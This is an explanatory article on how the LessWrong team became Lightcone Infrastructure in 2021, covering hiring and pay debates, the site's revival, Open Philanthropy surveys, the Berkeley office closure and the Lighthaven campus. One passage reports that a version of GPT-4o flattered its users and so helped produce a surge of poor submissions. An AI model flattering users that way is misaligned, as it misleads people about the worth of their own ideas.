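# The LessWrong team becomes Lightcone Infrastructure: the October 2021 announcement and what followed

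## What the LessWrong team announced in October 2021, and why

Lightcone Infrastructure is a nonprofit organisation in Berkeley, California. It runs the discussion site LessWrong and builds software, events and workspaces for people who want the long-term future to go well, many of whom worry most about advanced AI. It took its present name on 1 October 2021, when its head, Oliver Habryka, announced in *The LessWrong Team is now Lightcone Infrastructure, come work with us!* that the LessWrong team was reorganising around a larger task. About half of the post explains the organisation's purpose, and the rest advertises jobs. LessWrong's index page on the organisation, *Lightcone Infrastructure* (2021), lists the post with 248 points (a score from readers' votes) and 71 comments.

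Habryka wrote for readers who already knew the people involved. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and human reasoning, founded LessWrong in 2009 as a place to discuss how to think clearly, and more and more of the discussion there has since been about AI. The rationality community grew up around the site and some related blogs, and many of its members live in or near Berkeley. It overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Many people in both hold to longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, so they care a great deal about existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In the post, Habryka treats rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists as one community, and his argument depends on this being roughly true.

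### The argument for a larger organisation

In 2017, when the old LessWrong was close to dead, Habryka founded a team to rebuild it. He believed then that the community could do a lot for the long-term future, and that the failing website was a key bottleneck to the community's health and growth.

Four years later, the website still seemed very important to him, but he wrote that keeping it in good shape "no longer seems sufficient". He had by then talked to over a thousand members of the community. For most of them, he wrote, the community was much larger than the site, and more often than not they contributed to the future through other parts of it. He thought those parts deserved the same kind of attention, and his team seemed the best placed to give it.

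The claim about where people's contributions run is fairly believable, even though Habryka gives no breakdown of those conversations. People who end up talking to the head of LessWrong probably care about LessWrong more than most, so one would expect them to overrate the site if anything. The claim about his own team is harder to assess, because he compares it with no other organisation. What he offers is a track record, in the form of five projects outside the website:

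- Grant-making software for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on existential risk, and for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grant programme that Tallinn mainly finances. The team had begun it a little over a year earlier, and it had helped distribute over $30 million.
- Meetups. The team helped with dozens of online events during the pandemic, and with hundreds of in-person ones in 2019 and 2021 as part of a worldwide round of gatherings for readers of the blogger Scott Alexander.
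- Two more forums, which the team helped to build and run: the EA Forum, for effective altruists, and the AI Alignment Forum, for research on making AI systems pursue intended goals.
- A five-day retreat for 60 to 70 people whose work Habryka thought highly effective in making human extinction less likely.
- An office in the Bay Area for organisations that work on the long-term future.

These are Habryka's own figures, and they measure activity. The $30 million was other people's money, and others decided how to spend it with the help of his team's software. He says only that the projects it funded have the potential for a substantial effect. Still, the list is evidence that the team could do work that had little to do with running a website, which he needed to show.

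The announcement came after the change. Habryka wrote that he had been reorganising the team for the past year. In *Lightcone Infrastructure*, a later funding application on the donation site Manifund, he dates a policy of "end-to-end ownership" to early 2021. Under this policy, the team would take responsibility for the success of the whole community and look for important work that nobody else was doing.

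### The name, the teams and the legal status

By this point, "the LessWrong team" could mean either the whole organisation or the few people in it who ran the website. At one meeting, Habryka used "LessWrong" three times in a single sentence about who should set priorities for what. His colleagues laughed, and he decided that the organisation needed a new name.

The team chose the name Lightcone Infrastructure after many rounds of suggestions, some from OpenAI's language model GPT-3. In physics, an event's future light cone is everything that a signal from it could ever reach without travelling faster than light. Habryka liked the light cone as a symbol of how much humanity stands to gain or lose, because if things go right, flourishing life could fill almost all of it, across billions of galaxies and for some 10³⁶ years. The more modest word "Infrastructure" describes things that other people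 use to do their work.

Habryka became chief executive of the renamed organisation. He would oversee a campus team and a site team for LessWrong, which a colleague named Ruby would lead. He advertised three jobs: a software engineer for the website; a generalist for the campus team, who would help build "a thriving in-person rationality and longtermism community in the Bay Area"; and an engineer and product manager to take charge of the S-Process, the procedure and software SFF uses to combine several evaluators' judgments into grants. He also invited pitches for other infrastructure projects, and applications from anyone who wanted to build a campus for 1,000 people.

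In October 2021 that campus was an aspiration, and the team had nothing larger than its office. The post does not mention Lighthaven, the event campus that Lightcone later made from a Berkeley hotel. LessWrong dates the notice that opened Lighthaven for bookings to 30 September 2023.

The new name did not change the team's legal status. The LessWrong team had operated as part of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning. A reader considering a donation asked in the comments whether this was still so, and was told that Lightcone and CFAR were the same legal entity but essentially different organisations, with no overlap in leadership and one person who filed taxes and expenses for both. Habryka later moved the work out of CFAR and into a new charity, as he explains on Manifund. Lightcone Infrastructure now has its own listing as a tax-exempt nonprofit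 on the donation site Every.org.

### What Habryka had expected of the website

Habryka says in the post that a good website no longer seemed sufficient, but doesn't explain what it was insufficient for or what had changed. One reader found the phrase strange and asked whether he had ever thought a good website was sufficient.

He replied in the comments under the post that this was roughly right. He had never believed that a great LessWrong would by itself deal with existential risk in most possible futures. But he had thought that in a good number of them his work on the site would make the difference, with everyone else also doing their part, and he had expected the online side to be enough to achieve much of that. He still believed he had improved the odds somewhat, but he now thought other pieces had to be in place before most of the hoped-for improvement could happen.

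This is more careful than the post but also harder to check, since he mentions no event or failure that changed his mind. In reply to another question, he said which pieces he meant. The concrete one was a campus where people could have "really good high-bandwidth communication", meaning roughly the fast, rich exchange people get from talking in the same room. He then listed three capacities that were more abstract, which he considered quite important if artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI that can do most of what people can) and some other existential risks are to turn out well: research and truth-seeking, action in a crisis, and high-stakes negotiation. He did not derive the campus from these capacities, which leaves open how well it follows from them.

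### Whether a campus follows from the three capacities

The connection looks closest in research. Habryka thought the community had to be really good at research and at finding out what is true, because otherwise parts of the alignment problem would not get solved. On Manifund he adds that, while running LessWrong, the team repeatedly ran into obstacles that neither better features nor a better online community would have removed, because people needed a kind of communication that is very hard to have at a distance. If so, this is the best reason he gives for a campus. But he describes none of these cases, and he wrote this while asking for money to run a campus.

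A comment on the same page offers some evidence that the website was valuable on its own. Steven Byrnes, a full-time alignment researcher who does not live in California, wrote that he could not have entered the field without LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, and that he still relied on them heavily. In his experience, their comment threads were much more productive than those elsewhere on the internet. Byrnes is one person and may be unusual, but his case is pretty much what Habryka had hoped for in 2017, and it happened without a campus.

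Shared buildings are less clearly suited to crises. Habryka guessed that before AGI the world would see something like ten more years at least as crazy as 2020, and that in some of the futures that go well, people concerned about alignment are able to make use of such years and avoid being wiped out by them. People who share a building can decide things quickly, and it probably helps if they already trust each other. But the pandemic closed shared buildings in 2020, and Habryka's team moved events online to a virtual venue called the Walled Garden, where people spent over 4,000 hours by the team's count. A community that gathers in one city also risks having most of its members affected by the same local crisis.

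Habryka also found it plausible that a technical solution to alignment would not get used just because it existed, and that some of the people who held parts of it would have to negotiate over very large resources, much more coherently than people currently could. A campus might well help them agree among themselves. It would help less with the people they had to negotiate with, presumably AI companies and governments, who would have no special reason to spend time there, although several of the companies are just across the bay.

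The campus looks like a sensible bet for research but fits the rest less closely. Habryka was similarly measured in the comments, where he called a campus useful "in many worlds" and said he had many more concrete thoughts that would take a while to write up. One reader asked to hear more about the campus project and another asked what a "thriving community" would consist of, but neither got an answer in the thread.

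The post also assumes that the community is doing roughly the right things. The plan depends on this because bringing people together will strengthen whatever they are already doing. In 2021 Habryka was confident that the assumption held, and wrote that the community had achieved an enormous amount. He was much less confident by March 2023, when Lightcone closed its shared office. In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023), he explains that he had always thought the value of the space depended substantially on the wider ecosystem being roughly on track.

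### Hubs, and the requirement to live in Berkeley

The campus generalist role required people to be in Berkeley full-time, and a reader named Jacob objected. He wrote that it had sounded close to his dream job until he reached that line. He had just been talking to a friend who wanted to leave finance for AI safety but hesitated because every organisation he might join would make him move to the Bay Area, away from a community, a house and a partner with a job. Jacob also thought the arrangement was inefficient because, in his view, Bay Area organisations were competing for the same few people and complaining of a talent shortage while New York, Austin, Seattle and London were full of qualified people with nowhere to apply. He wanted Lightcone to start an office somewhere else, rather than open this job to people outside the Bay Area.

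A member of the team replied that they would love to. The team's picture of success in the next five to ten years included a major hub of, for example, 500 people in the Bay Area, with growing hubs of 200, 100 or 50 in several other cities. But an office needs organisations to fill it. The Bay Area already had several, whereas in New York someone would first have to find founding teams and help them to the point where they could employ people. Lightcone therefore started in Berkeley. The other hubs depended on new organisations, which an office could encourage but not supply.

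Other readers discussed remote work in general. One would happily have accepted the lower pay but could not move, and conceded that teams who are "actually trying" do better in one place. A strategy consultant disagreed, having noticed no correlation between remote work and team effectiveness in a decade of work with dozens of organisations, some in offices and some fully remote, but admitted that this was anecdotal. Another reader made a narrower defence that is easier to accept, which was that people building a physical campus have to be where the campus is. The move was at least possible for applicants abroad, since the team had sponsored visas many times and four-fifths of its members were not American.

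### Pay at industry rates minus 30%

Pay led to a longer argument. Habryka described the policy as paying rates "competitive with industry salary minus 30%", with salaries expected to start at $150,000 a year plus healthcare. He was open to paying someone who would make $450,000 in industry 70% of that, or $315,000, which means they would give up $135,000 a year. By the same rule, the $150,000 starting salary corresponds to an industry job paying about $214,000.

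It was unclear which salary the 30% would be deducted from. One reader pointed out that 70% of an average local programmer's wage would be too low for the people Lightcone wanted, while 70% of the highest offer a person could get seemed reasonable, because the highest offer usually includes extra pay for something unpleasant about the job. Habryka confirmed that he meant roughly 70% of the highest offer. Lightcone could not do this in extreme cases. For example, it could not have paid Sam Bankman-Fried billions if he had joined the team instead of founding the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Habryka also had not worked out how to determine what someone's best offer would be. He thought he might ask a third party for an estimate or discuss the evidence with the applicant.

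Several readers thanked him for publishing figures at all. The main critic, who wrote as AI_WAIFU, asked why salaries should be discounted if billions of galaxies depended on this work and effective altruism had as much money as it seemed to have in 2021. AI_WAIFU argued that only so many people will take a pay cut because they value the results. A lower salary now also tends to mean lower salaries later, so the loss over a career could be far larger than 30% of one year's pay. The critic added that a committed person could instead keep a job in industry and donate, and would be free to stop at any time. AI_WAIFU also objected that paying people less the more they share their employer's values gives them a reason not to share those values, or to lie about it.

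The defence began with an analogy in which you and your neighbour both want a hedge between your properties, and the neighbour is a landscaper who charges $100 an hour. It is not clearly fair for you to pay the full rate, since the neighbour benefits from the hedge too. Another reader replied that if the hedge benefits many more people than the two of you, everyone who cares about it should chip in to hire someone at the market rate, and the person who does the work can then donate if they like. That seems right for Lightcone, because everybody gains if humanity survives, and the analogy gives no reason why the staff should cover such a large share of the cost.

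Two other arguments for the discount are somewhat stronger. Many nonprofits pay even less, so Lightcone's offer would be a raise for anyone coming from a charity that paid, say, 40% below industry, and Lightcone could offer more once it ran out of such people. The discount might also keep out applicants who only want the money and would later work for their own advancement. The critics answered that Lightcone could fire such people, and that the discount also keeps out those who believe in the mission but do not want their employer to underpay them on purpose.

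Five days after the announcement, a software engineer who donated to longtermist organisations made the case for market pay at more length in *Considerations on Compensation* (2021). The engineer argued that an organisation with plenty of money and little time should want as many qualified applicants as possible. Bad publicity was a weak reason to hold back, because a headline about a charity paying engineers $300,000 reads much the same as one about half a million. A commenter on the post replied that Lightcone would find it extremely easy to hire and was "if anything overpaying", since 70% of what the largest technology companies pay is far more than most very small startups offer. The engineer thought this overlooked how small the pool was. Perhaps a low five-digit number of software engineers in the United States already shared the mission, and many of them lived elsewhere and would not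 want to move. If that estimate is roughly right, the Berkeley rule and the pay rule each made the other a greater obstacle to hiring.

Habryka reports on Manifund that he added about one person a year to Lightcone's core team of seven. He describes the slow growth as deliberate, because a small team can change direction more easily, so the later hiring does not settle the question.

He did keep the discount. In October 2023, *Hiring*, an advertisement for a venue manager, offered $120,000 or 30% less than the applicant's equivalent industry salary, whichever was higher. Lightcone's general policy is still to pay 70% of what a person would make in industry, but it now caps pay at around $300,000 to $400,000 because some AI salaries have passed $5 million. The cap takes effect at an industry salary of roughly $430,000 to $570,000, a range that includes the engineer's $450,000 in the 2021 example.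 Someone with a $5 million offer would have to give up more than 90% of it to work at Lightcone.

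## The website from its revival in 2017 to 2026

In *The LessWrong Team is now Lightcone Infrastructure, come work with us!*, Habryka counted the revival of LessWrong among his team's achievements. Accounts differ on when the old site declined. In Lightcone Infrastructure's Manifund application, he writes that Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, stopped maintaining the site around 2012, and that by 2016 it had about 25% of its peak activity in 2015. That peak year looks too late, because *LessWrong analytics February 2009 to January 2017* (2017), which uses Google Analytics data, shows traffic in general decline from early 2012, and the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry on LessWrong puts activity in 2015 at a fraction of its former level. However, the team's analyst described a "Great Decline" from 2015 to 2017,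 so contributions may have held up longer than traffic.

The site had declined partly because its main writers had left. Around 2013, Yudkowsky turned to fan fiction and Scott Alexander started his own blog, Slate Star Codex. Before the rebuild, one contributor tried to get everyone to come back at once, and reported in *LessWrong 2.0* that the former posters who replied were sorry the site had faded and liked the idea. In 2017, Habryka thought that nobody had had the motivation, authority and resources to stop the decline. Alexander doubted that a revival would work, partly because he thought Yudkowsky had a rare talent for making very different subjects feel like parts of one philosophy.

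The new team set out its plans in *Welcome to Lesswrong 2.0* (2017). Habryka and Ben Pace worked on the project full-time, and Matthew Graves helped part-time from MIRI. They replaced the old software, a copy of Reddit's code from about 2009 that almost no developer had managed to work on. Moderation had depended on a few people who had crude tools and tended to burn out, so the team planned to let a large group of trusted users hide comments and pause heated threads. Votes from people whom other trusted users had voted up would count for more. Authors would also be able to moderate the discussion under their own posts, which the team hoped would suit writers who valued the independence of a blog.

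Other organisations adopted the new software. When the EA Forum's old technology was nearing the end of its life, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) decided to move the forum to LessWrong's code, as it explained in *EA Forum 2.0 Initial Announcement*. Habryka also lists the Progress Forum and a forum for Sam Harris's "Waking Up" as users of the code.

### How far the site recovered

The team opened a public test version on 20 September 2017 and asked Yudkowsky to publish his book *Inadequate Equilibria* there to attract people. The results were mixed for the first two years. In November 2018 the user Said plotted posts and comments over the site's life in *History of LessWrong*. A reader remarked that the relaunch had hardly affected the figures. A team member replied that the launch was fairly visible in the team's own graphs, but agreed that it had done little for the number of comments.

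In *Data Analysis of LW* (2019), the team's analyst found that about three-quarters as many people were posting each month as in the past, and that more new users were voting and reading than ever before. Commenting was still far below its old level. The median post had doubled in length to about 1,000 words, and the analyst suspected that people had moved the chattier uses of the old site to Facebook and other social media. In a quick count that the analyst had little confidence in, about 5% of new users were still returning after three months, compared with about 20% historically.

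About as many users left as arrived, so most measures had not grown much since the launch. A reader argued that a very useful site should grow without deliberate effort. The analyst agreed, and inferred that LessWrong was not yet giving its users that much value. Two years earlier, though, the site had nearly become a read-only archive.

A few months before the team changed its name, the outside evaluator Nuño Sempere accepted that the community had recovered from its decline. The EA Forum's entry quotes his sentence on this from *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (2021). He was modest about his methods, and thought the field was messy and very far from the kind of quantified comparison that the charity evaluator GiveWell makes. It was fair to call the site "revived" in October 2021, because it had recovered from near collapse and was holding steady.

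At the end of 2024, Lightcone Infrastructure reported that activity had risen four- to fivefold since 2017 on almost all measures, to about twice the old site's peak, and that users had added about 30,000 posts and 100,000 comments. Many measures had peaked in 2023, which Habryka attributed largely to the launch of ChatGPT, Yudkowsky's essay "List of Lethalities" on the dangers of AI, and Yudkowsky's article in *TIME*. Since most measures were flat in 2019, much of the growth probably came from this increased interest in AI. That interest would have helped any established forum on the subject, though Lightcone can take credit for having one in working order at the time.

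For 2025, Lightcone Infrastructure reported almost twice as many users as in previous years and around 65% more visits and page views. Habryka added that AI agents now distort these counts, which probably overstate the increase by a factor of about two. That would leave roughly 50% more users and a third more views. The yearly totals show a smaller rise in views, from about 20 million from 3 million users in the 2024 account to 22 million from 4.2 million users in 2025. Habryka estimated that only 3,000 to 30,000 users were active by the usual standards of websites.

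### The AI Alignment Forum

In 2018 the team opened the AI Alignment Forum as a subset of LessWrong, and the site's activity figures include it. The team wanted newcomers to be able to learn the main ideas of alignment by reading good explanations and the arguments about them. According to Lightcone Infrastructure, understanding alignment from public writing in 2017 took more than 200 hours, if it was possible at all, because the field depended on conversations with a few people, mostly at MIRI or around the researcher Paul Christiano. Habryka thinks the team largely succeeded, and that by 2020 many people could get started by reading the best posts for 20 to 30 hours.

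Christiano's research agenda is a good example. Alex Zhu wrote a list of questions and answers about it. Evan Hubinger, who now works at Anthropic, said this was the first time he had understood the whole agenda and was a major factor in his coming to work on it. Yudkowsky responded to Zhu in public, where other researchers could read the exchange. Habryka doubts that most such work would have been published without the forum. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, wrote in 2020 that the forum had improved the field's teaching materials "from 0.1 to 3 out of 10". Lightcone chose these testimonials for a fundraising post, but they do describe specific effects of the forum.

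Habryka makes the bolder claim that ideas from LessWrong have heavily shaped the leadership of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. This may well be true, but it is not obviously good. His first example is Shane Legg, an early LessWrong poster who credits Yudkowsky for his decision to work on AGI and who co-founded DeepMind, one of the companies now racing to build it. Habryka himself guesses in the same post that the wider community's harms are comparable in size to its benefits, and that it is unclear whether its overall effect is good or bad.

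### Open Philanthropy's surveys

The best evidence about the site's effect on people comes from two invitation-only surveys by Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that used to fund Lightcone. It asked people doing work it considered promising, on AI safety and other catastrophic risks, what had helped them get involved or become more effective. About 200 people responded in 2020 and about 350 in 2023. Eli Rose, who carried out the first survey, explains that he and his colleague Claire Zabel focused on people who were likely to have been influenced by something fairly recently.

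For 2020, Open Philanthropy weighted the answers by how much impact it expected each respondent's work to have, and estimated what each organisation had spent per point of impact. In 2023 it asked about many possible influences by name, had respondents pick their top four, and counted the mentions. Habryka then divided some of those counts by his budget estimates.

| | Dollars per impact point, 2020 (lower is better) | Top-four mentions, 2023 | Mentions per $1 million, Habryka's estimate |
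|---|---|---|---|
| SPARC (a mostly volunteer-run programme) | 9 | – | – |
| LessWrong | 46 | 40, plus 15 for Lightcone's other work | 6.8 |
| 80,000 Hours (careers advice) | 88 | 125 | 6.4 |
| CEA and the EA Forum | 223 | – | – |
| CFAR | 273 | – | – |
| University groups | – | 90 | 5.0 |
| Effective altruism conferences | – | 70 | 3.6 |
| Open Philanthropy | – | 60 | – |
| Yudkowsky's writing | – | 45 | – |

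The 2020 result is impressive, but SPARC's figure leaves out the value of its volunteers' time. Open Philanthropy also chose which organisations to include partly by how easily it could get their budgets. Lightcone's narrow lead in the last column means very little, because Open Philanthropy rounded the mentions to the nearest five. Rounding alone could move Lightcone's figure by about 0.6, which is more than the gap to 80,000 Hours. Habryka calls the calculation an abuse of numbers and concludes only that Lightcone is competitive with the best options.

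Rose later commented on Lightcone's use of the surveys, and Lightcone Infrastructure reprints what he wrote. He had worked on several grants to Lightcone, but he felt no personal debt to LessWrong and had never much liked its "vibes". He thought the site and the AI Alignment Forum had been strongly positive for AI safety, and that the surveys were good evidence of a large effect on people's careers. But people were in the sample because something had gone right for them, so anyone LessWrong had permanently put off AI safety would probably not have been invited. The surveys did ask about negative effects, but Rose doubted that this method captures them well.

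He also allowed that the same discussions might have been better somewhere else. One critic whom Habryka quotes thinks this is likely, because LessWrong may draw writing away from blogs and newsletters that would reach more people. The same critic argues that weighted votes and letting authors moderate their own comment sections, two ideas from the 2017 plan, encourage groupthink. The surveys of what influenced people can't settle whether the discussions would have been better elsewhere, because they don't measure what would have influenced people without LessWrong.

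For a donor, the more important caveat is that users write most of LessWrong's content, so extra money may add little. Rose guessed that returns diminish perhaps 3 to 10 times more steeply than for many other grantees, and called this "a very made-up number". He also saw reasons on the other side, such as his sense that thoughtful design can improve online discussion. If his guess is roughly right, the surveys support keeping LessWrong open much more strongly than they support spending more on it.

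### AI-written submissions and the 2025 rebuild

By 2025 the team had more writing than it could comfortably read. Lightcone Infrastructure reports that language models seem to send hundreds to thousands of people a day to LessWrong as one of the best places to talk about AI, and that they also help write a large number of poor submissions. The amount of new content more than tripled during the year, and much of it broke the site's rules on AI-written text. Rejections jumped in March, which Habryka blames on a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that flattered its users. The flattery presumably persuaded more people that their ideas were worth publishing.

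Moderators still have to look through all these submissions, because some of the newcomers could become great contributors. The team tried several automatic detectors for AI-written text and built a new moderation screen modelled on a fast email program. Habryka estimates that the screen cut processing time by about 40%. If he means time per submission, three times as many submissions would still take about 1.8 times as much work, which fits his remark that the workload had gone up drastically.

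The team also spent about eight staff-months rewriting the site's code, which had become tangled and was hard for AI coding assistants to navigate. The site is now faster than ever and the assistants have much less trouble with the code, but Habryka says the decision to rewrite it was controversial among his staff. A new front-page feed selects recent and archived writing for each reader. Habryka, who reads the site for about two hours a day, had found that a plain list of recent comments didn't work even for him. He isn't satisfied with the feed either, because it shows too many old posts and too little current discussion.

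### Websites for other people

Some of Lightcone's most widely read work in 2025 was for outside authors. It designed and built the website for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how advanced AI might arrive, which the AI Futures Project published in April. The site drew about 5 million users and 10 million page views that year, more users than LessWrong but about half as many page views. Lightcone also worked on the website and marketing for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI's book on the danger of superhuman AI, and built a site within a week for *Deciding to Win*, a report on reforming the Democratic Party. The report's team added a disclaimer that hiring Lightcone did not imply support for its other activities or its philosophy.

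Habryka puts Lightcone's share of the credit at around 30% for *AI 2027*, 7% for the book and 35% for the political report. Only the first can be compared with another estimate, the AI Futures team's own, which is closer to 15%. People tend to overrate their share of joint work, so the other two may be high as well. Habryka argues that no other team could have done a comparably good job on *AI 2027*, and points to the many groups that later asked for similar websites. He guesses that all this attention did good, but says this is "certainly not obvious", and he thinks the timelines in *AI 2027* are too short.

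His plans for 2026 included a sequel with the AI Futures team and possibly video production. For LessWrong, he wanted to go back to building tools for writing and thinking with language models. The team had spent about two months on this in late 2024, but stopped because anything good would have taken a huge amount of work and probably been obsolete within a year. One donor, who had learned on the site to think seriously about AGI, expected the site's role to shrink because people can now discuss AGI in many other places.

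## The Berkeley offices and the Lighthaven campus

When the LessWrong team interviewed users, more and more of them said they had trouble finding collaborators and getting good feedback. Habryka wrote in 2024 that these problems had come to look like substantially bigger bottlenecks to intellectual progress than anything a new site feature could fix. A year of lockdowns had left people with very little collaboration or feedback, so he saw the end of the pandemic as a chance to build better meeting places than before. This explanation is more concrete than the one he gave in 2021, but he doesn't say how many users the team interviewed, and by the time he wrote it Lightcone had put more than $22 million into a campus.

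### A shared office in rented rooms

The team first tested the idea quickly by opening the Lightcone Offices in August 2021. It rented space in a Berkeley branch of WeWork, a company that rents out ready-made offices, and had the offices running within three weeks. An ordinary lease would have taken longer to arrange and committed the team for one or two years before it knew whether people wanted an office. The team then spent about a year looking for a permanent location while remaining free to leave WeWork at two months' notice. According to *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, the rent was about 1.5 times what it needed to be.

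Around 100 people had more or less permanent access to the offices. Three organisations concerned with AI risk (FAR, AI Impacts and Encultured) had their main office there, and trainees from SERI MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to alignment research with mentors, came for two and a half months at a time. Lightcone also ran two houses where visitors could stay for up to three weeks. The team estimated that 500 to 600 people used the offices, including guests and people who came for parties.

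Each month the team paid $70,000 in rent, about $35,000 for food and drink, and about $5,000 for contractors. It estimated that its own staff time cost roughly $75,000 a year, or $6,250 a month. The total was about $116,000 a month, or $1.4 million a year, which came to a little under $1,200 a month for each regular member.

One reader mistook the staff cost for a monthly figure and calculated a total of $185,000 a month. Another reader then argued that this sum could pay for 50 new full-time researchers in Europe, while the office probably made 30 people about a third more productive, equivalent to only 10 extra researchers. The correct total would support about 31 people in Europe. The office would match that if nearly all of its roughly 100 members worked there full-time, but would do much worse if only 30 did.

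Ben Pace, who made many of the admission decisions, had a different objection to the comparison. In his experience, people who get free money for a cause mostly produce noise, and it is much harder to find 50 who will do specific, difficult things than 50 who will take the money. He also said that cost had little to do with the later decision to close, because he expected Open Philanthropy to keep paying.

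The team admitted people whose work on existential risk it respected, and people and organisations in good standing among effective altruists and longtermists, for example because they had major funding or widely read research. It kept out anyone who had broken important norms, for example by lying, and anyone it expected many members to find repellent. Pace wrote in the comments on *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* that the office was there to support the effective altruism community, and that Lightcone could not decide alone who belonged to it. He was replying to a reader who had assumed that Lightcone could filter people however it liked. Pace regularly tried to welcome people from poorly connected places, such as the first effective altruist from some country, even when he wasn't excited about them.

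### Habryka's doubts about the community

The team had planned to move the office into the Rose Garden Inn, a Berkeley hotel it had recently bought. In January 2023 it told members that it would close the office instead, and the last day was 24 March. Habryka and Pace agreed on the closure for rather different reasons.

Habryka had thought the office valuable only if the surrounding community was on track, and he no longer believed it was. He thought there was a real chance that building things for this community did harm, because Lightcone was growing everything around it "pretty indiscriminately". He had listed his doubts in October 2022, a month before the collapse of FTX. He thought a substantial fraction of alignment researchers were mainly trying to make their field look legitimate. He also found much of their work suspiciously hard to tell apart from work that makes AI more capable,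 and it seemed to him that public warnings about AGI had made people more eager to build it.

Habryka's main technical example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. He feared that it makes unsafe systems look safe while they are still weak, so people take the problem less seriously. He also guessed that this research had removed an obstacle to selling AI products and so brought much investment into the AI race.

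The fraud at FTX then made things worse. The company's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been part of effective altruism for years, and Habryka thought that only the scale of the fraud was very unusual, not its causes. He saw the same lax attitude to honesty in much of the wider community, and the same readiness to go ahead with plans because the expected results seemed good.

A reader who went through the list objected that most of it had little to do with an office. The objection is fair, since shared desks do not cause anyone to train a model dangerously, and a project can help the better parts of a flawed community. Pace answered by describing how an office could do damage. A smart, charismatic person with terrible ethics could gain good standing, join the office, and recruit other capable people who expect to do good by working for them. He added that if the office had existed five years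 earlier, he would have expected Bankman-Fried to get an invitation had he asked. I think this connects Habryka's general worry to the office fairly well, because admitting people for their standing repeats any mistakes the community makes about whom to trust.

Other readers thought Habryka was too harsh on the field. One estimated that 10 to 20% of researchers mainly wanted to make alignment look legitimate, whereas Habryka would have counted basically all of DeepMind's safety work. Rohin Shah, who works there, agreed that a fair amount of his own work had this aim and defended it as worthwhile, but called it "pretty wild" to describe all of DeepMind's work that way. They were partly talking about different things, since Shah listed the research his teams had done, while Habryka was asking what motivated it, which is much harder to count.

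Habryka was also suspicious of his own reasons. He noted that people often feel alienated when their social circle becomes more professional and then invent fancy rationalisations for preferring the old days.

One of his doubts was that, by founding the office, he had helped entrench a social hierarchy that had little to do with what he cared about. Although he was better connected than almost anyone, he had felt stressed about being left out of some important inner circle. He had also given in to strong pressure to keep out people who were interesting but a bit awkward, which he thought was probably a terrible mistake. Many alignment researchers had told him that they thought more clearly once they got away from Berkeley. He blamed the pressure to hold certain views and display "good judgement", and thought this pressure had become harsher as money grew scarce after FTX. He did not know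 whether the researchers' work had improved. If it had, that would count against the 2021 argument that a campus would help research.

### Pace's objections to the office

Pace shared many of these worries, but he mostly thought Lightcone could do something better with its time. He felt he had to spend at least a fifth of his week in a space, and ideally half, to understand how it was working, which was hard with a second site at the hotel. Once he had promised people desks and lunch, his job was mostly to stay out of their way, so he couldn't easily experiment with ways to improve how they argued or what they worked on. He would rather have met the SERI MATS trainees at a four-day workshop and then invested in the best few than hosted all of them for months.

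He was also disappointed by how little members invested in one another. He had hoped for a common spirit, expressed in things like songs and in-jokes, but few new projects came out of the space except between people who already had a long history together. Alex Mennen did, however, give talks on mathematics, and John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, ran exercises for the others.

Over the last year, admission had come to depend mainly on good standing, and Pace trusted this less and less. One newcomer told him they were looking for "the next Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano". When he asked which of Yudkowsky's qualities they meant, they didn't know much about Yudkowsky and had picked up the phrase from a colleague. A member he interviewed said they often could not tell whether new people were interested in the research or in how to get rewarded for it.

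Those interviews also gave him reasons to regret the closure. He talked to the heads of the three resident organisations and 13 other members, for about 45 minutes each, and learned of several benefits of the office that he had not known about. He doesn't list them, but one SERI MATS participant wrote in the comments that being around other alignment researchers had more than tripled how fast they learned. That is one person's impression, and it compares the office with having no such colleagues. Another commenter understood that the resident organisations had raised money from the same funders for a new office within a few weeks. If so, closing the office freed Lightcone from running it but did little to slow the growth that worried Habryka.

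### From run-down hotel to campus

Lightcone had completed its purchase of the Rose Garden Inn around 4 November 2022, a week before FTX filed for bankruptcy. It borrowed the $16.5 million purchase price. The hotel was in very bad condition, and renovating it cost about $6 million more. Habryka said he had a "deep deep hatred" for mould and water damage. The people who had built LessWrong managed the construction themselves for about a year. Habryka takes this as support for his policy of hiring generalists, and it is pretty good evidence that the team could learn an unfamiliar trade.

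They named the campus Lighthaven. It has about 20,000 square feet indoors and another 10,000 outdoors. When it opened for bookings in 2023, it had more than 30 bedrooms, including ten in a guesthouse a block away.

Habryka designed the campus around small conversations. At an ordinary conference, a group talking in a hallway can grow to 20 or more people, most of whom are just listening. Lighthaven has many nooks, indoors and out, that suit groups of two to six and become uncomfortable beyond about eight, so growing groups tend to split up. The nooks are fairly private, but visitors can still find the person they are looking for. Much of the design comes from the architect Christopher Alexander, whose book *A Pattern Language* describes features that make shared spaces pleasant to use.

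Visitors clearly like Lighthaven. At conferences that asked about the venue, the median rating up to the end of 2024 was 10 out of 10 and the average was 9.4, and the organisers of every annual conference there wanted to come back. These ratings don't measure whether the conversations led to better work, but organisers also estimated what the venue was worth to them. Lightcone asked groups it already knew for the most they would pay before choosing another venue, estimated its own extra cost of hosting them, and charged the midpoint. On average, the organisers' figure was about twice Lightcone's cost. At that ratio, an event that cost Lightcone $10,000 to host would be worth $20,000 to its organisers, who would pay $15,000 and come out $5,000 ahead. Organisers who named a lower figure got a lower price, so if anything they had a reason to understate the value.

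### How it differs from the closed office

In early 2025 a reader asked why Lightcone was prioritising Lighthaven, which seemed to be basically the same thing with higher production values, after closing the offices two years earlier as possibly harmful. The team replied that Lighthaven charges for most of what it provides, which makes relationships with its users less strange and less sycophantic. They said it mostly hosts programmes and gives long-term space to only 10 to 20 people, including Lightcone's own staff. They also said its events bring in people from neighbouring communities, making it less insular than the office was. Pace added that it comes close to what he had wished for in 2023, a kind of ongoing festival with a small office attached.

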